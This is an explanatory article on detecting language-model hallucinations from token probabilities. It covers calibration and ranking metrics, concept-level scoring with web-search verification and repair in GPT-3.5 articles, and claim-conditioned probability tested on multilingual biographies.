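# Detecting Language Model Hallucinations from the Probability of Concepts, and Whether Probability Tracks Truth

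## Token probabilities, hallucinations and how a detector is scored

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Because the model already computes these probabilities, using them to look for hallucinations takes little extra computation. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. Concept probability methods look only at the words that carry a sentence's facts, such as names, dates and places, and flag the improbable ones. How well this works depends on how closely the model's probabilities match whether its statements are true.

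The term "hallucination" covers several kinds of failure. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish statements that contradict or invent facts about the world from output that departs from the user's instructions, a supplied document or the model's earlier reasoning. Many experiments use a cruder definition and count every wrong answer to a question with a known answer, including arithmetic mistakes that few people would call hallucinations.

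### From scores to probabilities

At every step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model is asked where the novelist Vladimir Nabokov was born, and only four tokens can start its answer. Their logits are 3 for "Saint", 2 for "St", 1 for "Moscow" and 0 for "Paris". The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 31.2. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so each later probability depends on everything already written. After "Saint", for example, "Peters" might have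 a probability of 0.90 and "Paul" 0.10. After "Saint Peters", "burg" might have a probability of 1.

| Token | Probability | Logprob | Entropy at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.644 | −0.440 | 0.948 |
| Peters | 0.900 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| burg | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability, so raising $e$ to the logprob gives the probability back. Companies that sell access to a model through an API (an interface for other programs) report logprobs if they report probabilities at all.

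The sequence probability of an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For "Saint Petersburg" that is 0.644 × 0.900 × 1.000, or 0.58. An extra token can never raise the product, so long answers look dubious merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logprobs first:

$$\text{Perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

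The average logprob here is −0.182 and the perplexity is 1.20. A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1. The one-token answer "Moscow" would have had a perplexity of 11.5.

Entropy takes in the tokens the model did not write as well as the one it did:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, as at "burg". With a vocabulary of four tokens, it is at most 1.39, which it reaches when all four are equally likely. The mean entropy over the three positions is 0.42. Anyone using an API has to approximate entropy, because the API returns logprobs for only a few top tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) treats all the remaining tokens as a single "other" token, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

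A detector has to reduce such a table to one number. The concept score is usually the minimum over a concept's tokens, here 0.64. An average would be higher because it would include "burg", but the certainty of "burg" comes from the spelling of "Saint Petersburg" and has nothing to do with Nabokov. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that in all five models they examined, later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than the first piece.

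### Why a wrong answer might be improbable

Probability-based detectors assume that when a model is about to write something false, its probability is spread over many tokens, and the one it writes has a low share. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi often should put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the model has little to go on, so the distribution is flat and whichever profession it writes is probably wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that looks like the second case. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

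The way these models learn gives the assumption some support. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by adjusting the network to give high probability to the next token across an enormous body of text. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the tokens that actually came next, so misplaced confidence raises it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the intuition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*: a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by being less confident, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement.

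Kalai and colleagues express a version of this algebraically. They pick a cut-off, multiply the probability of every text above it by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ equals, up to sign, the difference between the probability the model puts on texts above the cut-off and the share of training text that lies there. If training has settled at a minimum, the slope is zero, so the two quantities are equal.

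This does not stop a model from hallucinating. Some facts follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues, extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If a model has no information about a date and its probabilities reflect this, it gives each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365, so a detector could still catch the guess easily with a threshold.

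The weakness of token probabilities is that pretraining fits them to text, which is not a representative sample of the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. The paper also discusses a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 60% of the time. A model of text should reproduce how often people write "heads", which may be more than 60%. A model that tries to predict the next toss correctly should put all its probability on heads, and a user who wants the odds needs 0.6. All three are proper uses of a probability over the same two words, but a logprob alone doesn't show which one applies.

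A simpler problem is that the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) points out that logprobs measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. In the Nabokov example, "Saint" and "St" begin the same answer, so the model gave the right city a probability of 0.88, although the token it wrote had a probability of only 0.64.

Most people use instruction-tuned models rather than base models. Developers make these by training a base model further, first on examples of good responses and then usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or a scoring program prefer. Wagner and Abend note that the reward attaches to single outputs. The surest way to maximise it is to put all the probability on the best-rewarded response, and only an added penalty for diverging from the earlier model limits this. This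 training does much less than base-model training to keep confidence in line with frequency.

### Two things "correlation" can mean

The claim that probability correlates with truth can mean that the number is right or that the order is right.

Calibration concerns the number. Answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps by bin size:

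$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Instruction tuning worsens calibration as measured by ECE. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat format in which people normally use these models raised ECE by another 2.7. The size of the increase varied by model. From base model to tuned model in chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the large Llama 3.1 and from 0.04 to 0.24 for the small Qwen3. Each answer in a multiple-choice test is a single letter, so the token probability is also the answer probability, which is not the case in free text. Nakkiran and colleagues tested free-text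 answers by sampling many of them and grouping them by meaning. They also found that base models were well calibrated when answering briefly or in a sentence, and that tuned models were not reliably so.

Good ranking means that wrong answers look more suspect than right ones, whatever the actual scores are. Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong ones 0.97 and 0.96. These probabilities are badly calibrated, since average confidence is 97.5% and only half the answers are right, but a threshold at 0.975 separates right from wrong perfectly. Conversely, a score of 0.5 on every answer, when half are right, is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the wrong ones.

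The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Writing $u$ for the suspicion score:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The measure is called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve because it equals the area under a curve that shows, as the threshold moves from strict to lax, the share of wrong answers caught plotted against the share of right answers falsely flagged.

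Real scores, like the invented ones, can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, had a language model score thousands of true and false statements. In English, sequence probability was better calibrated than perplexity (an ECE of 0.123 versus 0.478) but worse at ranking (an AUROC of 0.552, barely above guessing, versus 0.724). Perplexity has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so the team rescaled it to that range, which may have added to its calibration error but did not affect its ranking.

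Good ranking is harder for a detector to achieve than good calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls calibration "the fixable part". Given some answers already marked right or wrong, a developer can fit a curve that converts raw scores into percentages that match how often the answers are right. If the curve always rises, it doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUROC, so it can't fix a score that ranks badly.

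AUROC can also be misleading when answers to easy and hard questions are pooled. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one but not right answers from wrong ones. In their measurements on mathematics and science problems, for every model and every certainty measure, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

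### Precision, recall and rejection

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but using a detector requires choosing one. Suppose a detector scores each of five answers by its lowest token probability: 0.20 (wrong), 0.35 (right), 0.50 (wrong), 0.80 (right) and 0.95 (right). The wrong answer has the lower score in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the detector flags every answer below 0.6, it flags three, two of which are wrong. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 2/3. Recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged, is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises precision to 1 and reduces recall to 1/2.

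The precision-recall curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the area under it is another common summary. Unlike AUROC, it has no fixed chance level. Chance equals the share of hallucinations in the data, because a detector that flags at random is right that often. A result can therefore look better than it is when hallucinations are common. In the GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues collected, annotators found errors in 1,392 of 1,908 sentences, which puts chance at 0.73. Ranking sentences by their average negative logprob gave an area of 0.83, which is 0.10 above chance. Using the same score to find the accurate sentences gave only 0.54, but chance was 0.27, so the improvement over chance was larger.

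The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, asks what a user gains by discarding the most suspect answers first. It tracks the accuracy of the answers that remain and compares the area under that curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards wrong answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

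For the five answers above, accuracy starts at 0.60 and goes to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the detector discards answers one at a time. The oracle gets 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random discarding stays at 0.60 on average. Taking the mean of each series as its area gives a PRR of 0.75. Some researchers stop the curve halfway, as *ReDAct* (2026) does, because almost any system looks accurate after discarding most of its answers.

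Kang and colleagues tested a wide variety of detectors on answers from the small open model LLaMA-3 8B. On short trivia questions, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 and PRR from 0.09 to 0.78. On biographies, where one response contains many facts, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.70.

Their comparison mixes methods that need very different access to the model. A black-box detector uses only the text. A grey-box detector, such as one based on concept probability, needs token probabilities but not the model's internal activations. A white-box detector reads the activations or other internals, which in practice means running the model on one's own machines. Papers use these labels differently. For example, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) counts methods that need only logits as white-box.

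## Scoring each concept in GPT-3.5's articles

Researchers had linked uncertain words to hallucination before chatbots became popular. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied small neural networks that each did one job, such as captioning photographs. Wherever a captioning model named an object or an action, they computed the entropy at that position and checked whether the word fitted the photograph. High-entropy words were more often hallucinations in all four models they tested. In the simplest model, no verb with an entropy below 0.8 was wrong, but 31% of verbs above 4.0 were. In the model built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the figures were 3% and 44%.

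They also tested a network that turned Wikipedia tables into sentences. Human judges found 99% of its lowest-entropy sentences faithful to the table, but only 41% of its highest-entropy ones. Fluency also fell, from 100% to 46%, so high entropy was partly a sign that the network was failing to write proper sentences. Modern chatbots rarely write broken sentences, so a detector can't rely on that signal.

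Xiao and Wang explained why entropy is only loosely linked to hallucination. Entropy rises when a model gives some probability to unsuitable words, which makes a hallucination more likely, but it also rises when several suitable words share the probability. If a model gives "sofa" and "couch" 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 but neither word is wrong. They then trained several copies of each captioning model and measured both the disagreement between copies and the average entropy within each copy. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with hallucination, while entropy within a copy had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.30. Token probabilities from a single model provide only the second measure, which had the weaker correlation.

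Xiao and Wang made a captioning model avoid words on which its copies disagreed. This reduced the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, but 4.6% of the captions became generic. They also warned that a very confident model could still hallucinate.

### From a sentence to a web search

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, applied the idea to a general-purpose language model and looked only at the words that carry facts. They used text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that came with token probabilities. It is the same model that Manakul and colleagues tested under the name GPT-3. The procedure handles an article one sentence at a time:

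1. The model writes a sentence. In the paper's example, it wrote that Rick Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher, born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
2. The model lists the sentence's concepts, here "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
3. A program computes a score for each concept from its token probabilities.
4. For each low-scoring concept, starting with the lowest, the model writes a yes/no question, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
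5. The program runs a web search on Bing, and the model answers the question from the results.
6. If the answer shows that the concept is wrong, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. Mahler's birthplace becomes Austin, Texas.
7. The program adds the corrected sentence to the article, and the model writes the next one.

Varshney and colleagues tried several tools for finding the concepts in a sentence. Given a sentence about someone who was born in Sydney in 1971 and grew up in its western suburbs, a named-entity tool found only "Sydney" and "1971". A keyword extractor added "born", "grew" and "city", which hardly need checking. They chose GPT-3.5 because it returned "Sydney", "1971" and "western suburbs". On average, it found 3.3 concepts in a sentence of 19 words.

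Checking stops at the first concept that fails. This reduces the number of searches, but a second false concept in the same sentence may never be checked with its own question.

### Average, product or minimum

A concept often has several tokens, so the program has to combine their probabilities. For a concept with token probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, Varshney and colleagues compared three scores, the average, the normalised product and the minimum:

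$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

$$\text{normalised product} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$$

The normalised product is one divided by the concept's perplexity. The paper defines each $p_i$ as the probability of the most probable token at that position. In the paper's tests the model always wrote that token, so $p_i$ is also the probability of the token it wrote.

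They preferred the minimum, and gave the name of the US president as an example. A model that is uncertain who the president is may give "Joe" a low probability. Once it has written "Joe", it gives "Biden" a probability close to 1, because the two words so often occur together. As with "burg" in "Saint Petersburg", that high probability doesn't reflect whether the claim is true. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, treating each word as one token.

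| Concept | Token probabilities | Average | Normalised product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.30, 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Joseph Robinette Biden Jr. | 0.30, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| A name with moderate doubt throughout | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the minimum flags the president's name. Writing the name in full raises the average and the normalised product further without reducing the model's uncertainty about who the president is. The average also ranks "Joe Biden" as safer than the name whose two tokens each have a probability of 0.60. Snel and Oh (2025) later supported this reasoning in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, finding that the first token of a hallucinated passage was far easier to detect than the tokens after it.

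The minimum ignores every probability except the lowest. Suppose a model writes "14 March" with a probability of 0.5 for the day and 0.5 for the month. The minimum is 0.5, but the probability of the whole date is only 0.25. The minimum also doesn't separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about its wording. Claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove the uncertainty about wording, and concept mass adds up the probabilities of the first tokens that could begin the same answer.

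The choice of formula has mattered less than the Biden example suggests. Varshney and colleagues report that the minimum had the largest area under the precision-recall curve for ranking individual concepts, but they don't give the areas. Manakul and colleagues had already compared the least probable token with the average across all the tokens in a sentence. Switching from the average to the least probable token raised the area for finding sentences with errors from 0.83 to 0.875, but lowered the area for finding accurate sentences from 0.54 to 0.505. The average was also better at finding completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented (0.389 against 0.359).

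The minimum and the normalised product also performed similarly on more recent models. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, scored whole answers from two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models on five sets of short-answer questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two methods' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on a set of mathematics problems, where the minimum scored 0.55 and the normalised product 0.79. The choice of model mattered much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

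### How well the score separated true from false

For their main test, Varshney and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for articles on 150 topics from sport, music, politics, film and other fields. They chose the topics from among the longest Wikipedia articles, to avoid obscure or ambiguous ones. They checked the first five sentences of each article, 750 in all, against web search results and marked each sentence and each concept as true or false. They also counted as hallucinations the few sentences for which they found no evidence either way.

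The authors did the marking themselves because they doubted that crowdworkers would do such laborious checking reliably. That is reasonable, but they don't report how often two of them agreed. When two annotators did a similar job on 201 sentences for Manakul and colleagues, their Cohen's kappa for true versus false was 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some labels in such data are therefore doubtful, so even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes.

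About 47.5% of the sentences contained a hallucination. The precision and recall in the paper imply that about a third of the concepts were false. If the false concepts had been spread at random, roughly 70% of sentences would have contained at least one, so they must have clustered in some of the sentences.

False concepts scored about 0.15 lower on average than true ones, but the paper's plot of hallucination against score suggests that the two groups overlapped a lot. The share of false concepts falls as the score rises, but the plot's scale runs only from 30% to 70%. Apparently more than a quarter of concepts were false even when the score was close to 1. For whole sentences, scored by the least probable token in any of their concepts, the scale runs from 45% to 80%.

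So a low score was more informative than a high one. A low score roughly doubled the chance that a concept was false, from a third to about two thirds, while a high score lowered it slightly at most, since it stayed above a quarter. Varshney and colleagues cautioned that the score "in no way provides a guarantee" that a hallucination is present, and their plot shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that a concept is true.

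They also tested whether picking out concepts helps. They ranked the sentences by their least probable token, first using every token and then using only the tokens in concepts. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.568 with every token and 0.623 with concept tokens only. Chance on this measure is the share of hallucinated sentences (Saito and Rehmsmeier, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, 2015), which is about 0.475 here.

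| Ranking of sentences | Area under precision-recall curve | Above chance | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.475 | 0 | 0% |
| Least probable of all tokens | 0.568 | 0.093 | 18% |
| Least probable concept token | 0.623 | 0.148 | 28% |

Restricting the score to concepts increased the gain over chance by more than half. This is the paper's best evidence for concept scoring, and it is plausible because the least probable token in a 19-word sentence may well be an "and" or a "who" where several other words would have fit equally well. Still, 0.623 is a weak result for a detector, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

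Sentence scores may correlate with errors partly because both depend on how many concepts a sentence contains. A sentence with six concepts has more chances to contain an error than a sentence with two. It also has more chances to contain an improbable token, so its minimum probability tends to be lower. A detector that only counted concepts might therefore do better than chance, but Varshney and colleagues didn't test one.

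Ranking sentences by the least probable of all their tokens worked much better for Manakul and colleagues, who used the same model. They got an area of 0.875, with chance at 0.73, which is more than half of the distance from chance to perfect. The same score covered 18% of that distance for Varshney and colleagues. Most of Manakul and colleagues' passages were about individual people, and the model had invented everything in 32 of the 238. Varshney and colleagues had a wider mix of topics and looked only at the first five sentences of each article. These differences in material may explain the gap, although neither paper tests this.

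### What the web search contributed

The paper's abstract reports a recall of about 88% for the detection technique. Varshney and colleagues measured this by checking every concept with a web search, without using token probabilities. For comparison, they also had the model answer the same yes/no questions from memory.

| How the model answered | Precision, concepts | Recall, concepts | Precision, sentences | Recall, sentences |
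|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 48% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| From web search results | 58% | 88% | 62% | 86% |

Out of 1,000 concepts, about 335 would be false. The web search would flag about 294 of them and miss 41, but it would also wrongly flag about 211 true concepts. Answering from memory was much worse. It classified 65% of concepts correctly, which is less accurate than calling every concept true (about 67%).

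The full procedure uses the score to choose which concepts to look up. Each check takes a web search and two more requests to the model, one to write the question and one to answer it. With 3.3 concepts per sentence, checking everything is slow and expensive, so skipping the high-scoring concepts would help. But many of those concepts were false, so skipping them could miss errors.

Varshney and colleagues plot recall against the threshold, but they don't state which threshold the full procedure used or how many searches that threshold saved. They also don't compare the score with picking the same number of concepts at random, the obvious way to measure its contribution. They describe the score as an additional signal that their method doesn't require. If a model doesn't provide probabilities, they suggest checking every concept or choosing some by another rule.

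### Repairs and the fall to 14.5%

Varshney and colleagues next tested the repair step on the sentences that the web search had flagged. Of every 100 flagged sentences, about 71 were false, and the model corrected 41 of these. It also made one of the 29 true sentences false. The paper reports that the model fixed 57.6% of the detected hallucinations and introduced errors into 3.06% of the false alarms. The abstract's claim that the repairs introduce no new hallucinations is therefore slightly overstated.

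Some successful repairs were drastic. GPT-3.5 had described William J. Flanagan Jr. as the head of a financial services firm in New York, and the repaired sentence correctly called him a retired admiral. Many of the failed repairs fixed only some of the errors. For the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith, the model corrected the birthplace and birth year but still gave the wrong year for the start of his career. In another case, it had written that Harry S. Kennedy was the 35th US president, and it changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but no longer about the subject of the article.

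When Varshney and colleagues ran the whole procedure, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. The results of the separate tests imply a smaller drop, to about 25%. Of the 47.5 false sentences in every 100, the web search would catch about 41, and the repair step would fix 23 or 24 of those. The repairs would also make a few true sentences false.

The extra improvement likely came from the model writing each new sentence after a corrected one. In the original articles, a sentence was more often false when an earlier sentence in the same article was false. Varshney and colleagues concluded that hallucinations cause further hallucinations. That pattern alone doesn't prove it, because a model that knows little about a topic will make mistakes throughout the article anyway. The drop to 14.5% is better evidence, since the topics were the same and only the procedure changed.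 But the search results can stay in the prompt while the model writes the next sentence, which could help whether or not errors spread.

The scores, the searches, the repairs and the corrected text that the model continued from all contributed to the fall from 47.5% to 14.5%, so it does not measure the effect of token probabilities alone.

### Smaller tests

Varshney and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, which also identified the concepts, wrote the questions and made the repairs. In this small test of 10 topics, the number of hallucinated sentences fell from 28 to 9 out of 50, or from 56% to 18%. The result suggests that the procedure can work with a much smaller model, but the test did not separately measure how well Vicuna's probabilities tracked the truth.

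A test on 50 questions from HotpotQA comes closer to separating the effect of the procedure from that of the web search. These questions require two steps, such as finding who founded a company and then where another of that person's companies has its headquarters. GPT-3.5 got 54% of them wrong on its own and 50% wrong after seeing some worked examples. Giving it web search results for the question reduced this to 38%. The full procedure, which checked the low-scoring concepts in each step of the answer, reduced it to 26%. More than half of the total improvement came with the web search alone. The remaining difference is six questions, which could be due to the extra searches and repairs as much as to the scores that triggered them.

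The last test used questions with a false premise, such as why golf balls are bigger than basketballs. Varshney and colleagues collected 50 that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, so its error rate started at 100%. With web search results in the prompt, it still got 76% wrong. They then had the model use the search results to check whether a question's assumptions were correct and rewrite the question if they weren't, which lowered the error rate to 24%. They checked every question this way, without using token probabilities.

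## Scoring claims and entities instead of single tokens

About a third of the lowest-scoring concepts in GPT-3.5's articles were true. One reason is that a token's probability falls whenever the model could plausibly have written something else, even if the alternative would not contradict what it wrote. For example, after "Her father was a" in a biography, the model might give "doctor" a probability of only 0.35 because "physician" would do just as well, or because the next word could be "wealthy". Neither alternative casts doubt on the father's profession, but one such as "lawyer" would.

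*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Surface form uncertainty is doubt about wording, such as whether to write "doctor" or "physician". Claim type uncertainty is doubt about which fact to mention next. Claim uncertainty is doubt about the fact itself, such as whether someone is a doctor or a lawyer. The paper's method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is designed to measure only claim uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, already removed much of the doubt about wording. CCP also removes the doubt about which fact comes next, and it needs only one answer.

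### How claim-conditioned probability works

CCP scores one short factual claim at a time, such as "Her father was a doctor in Vienna". In the experiments, GPT-4 split each text into claims and picked out the words that expressed each one.

For each word in a claim, the program takes the ten most probable words that the model could have written at that point. It substitutes each alternative for the original word and gives both versions to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small separate network that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the new version implies the original, the program treats the two as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a different answer to the same question. If it does neither, the alternative belongs to some other claim, and the program drops it. The score is the share of the remaining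 probability that has the same meaning as the written word:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{same meaning or contradiction}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j$ is the word the model wrote at position $j$, $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate for that position (the candidates include the written word), and $x_{<j}$ is the text before that position. The table gives invented probabilities for the word after "Her father was a".

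| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.35 | same meaning |
| physician | 0.20 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | contradiction |
| teacher | 0.05 | contradiction |
| wealthy | 0.20 | neither |
| local | 0.10 | neither |

The words with the same meaning add up to 0.55 and the contradictions to 0.15, so the CCP of "doctor" is 0.55 / 0.70, or 0.79. To get the uncertainty of a whole claim $C$, the program multiplies the scores of its words and subtracts the product from one:

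$$U(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} \text{CCP}(x_j)$$

Function words such as "was" and "in" automatically score 1. Suppose "father" also scores 1, and that after "in" the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "Vienna", 0.15 to "Salzburg" and 0.25 to "the", which might begin "the army". The CCP of "Vienna" leaves out "the", so it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. Multiplying this by the CCP of "doctor", 0.79, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the claim an uncertainty of 0.37. Using the raw probabilities of "doctor" and "Vienna" instead would give an uncertainty of 0.79.

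If all the alternatives to "doctor" were other professions, the raw probability and concept score of "doctor" would both still be 0.35, but its CCP would fall from 0.79 to 0.35. The claim's uncertainty would rise to 0.72.

If the NLI model finds no contradiction among the alternatives, the CCP is 1 and the written word appears safe, even if the language model gave it a probability of only 0.05. The score therefore depends heavily on the NLI model's classifications. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the size of the NLI model hardly mattered, since one with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million. Its input mattered more, and it worked best when it was given only the words of the claim up to the word being scored. When it was given the whole sentence up to that point, it classified too many alternatives as having the same meaning, and the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

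They also tried taking the minimum over a claim's words, as the concept score does over a concept's tokens. Compared with the product, this lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.64 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.13.

### Biographies in four languages

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies that seven models wrote in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian. For each combination of model and language, the biographies covered about 100 people, most of them famous. In English, they labelled the claims with FactScore, an automatic fact-checker that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has ChatGPT judge whether they support a claim. In the other languages, human annotators checked the claims.

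Three of the four baselines were the probability of the claim's word sequence, its perplexity, and the highest entropy at any of its words. The fourth, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the answer "True" when asked whether its own claim was true. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Model and language | CCP | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
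|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
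| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP scored highest in every row, by 0.01 to 0.07. This supports the idea that doubt about wording and order makes errors harder to detect. Even with that doubt removed, CCP was a weak detector. In English, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.17 above chance for Jais but only 0.02 to 0.05 above chance for the other three models.

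CCP did worst on the two OpenAI models. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that this was partly because OpenAI's API returned only five alternatives per token. But using five alternatives instead of ten lowered AUROC by only 0.02 in their test on Vicuna, so the limit can't explain much of the gap. For GPT-4, they point to the small number of false claims, about 15 out of 200, which makes the AUROC unreliable but doesn't systematically lower it.

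Every method also got worse as the biographies went on. The models tended to begin with well-known facts and then move on to more obscure ones, where they made more mistakes.

In the paper's test, CCP was competitive with FactScore, a fact-checker that could consult Wikipedia, but the sample was too small to show that CCP was better. On 100 of Vicuna's English claims that people had checked, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore 0.72. Only about 30 of these claims were false, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the difference could easily be chance. FactScore also gave only a yes or no, which usually lowers AUROC compared with a graded score.

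Individual scores could be badly wrong. CCP gave the highest possible uncertainty, 1.0, to the true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute. It gave only 0.185 to the claim that Stephen Hawking showed an early aptitude for science, which the annotators marked as false.

CCP added little running time. Generating and scoring 100 biographies took 20.1 seconds with the larger NLI model and 19.1 with the smallest, compared with 18.5 for sequence probability. These times exclude splitting the text into claims, for which the team used a paid OpenAI service.

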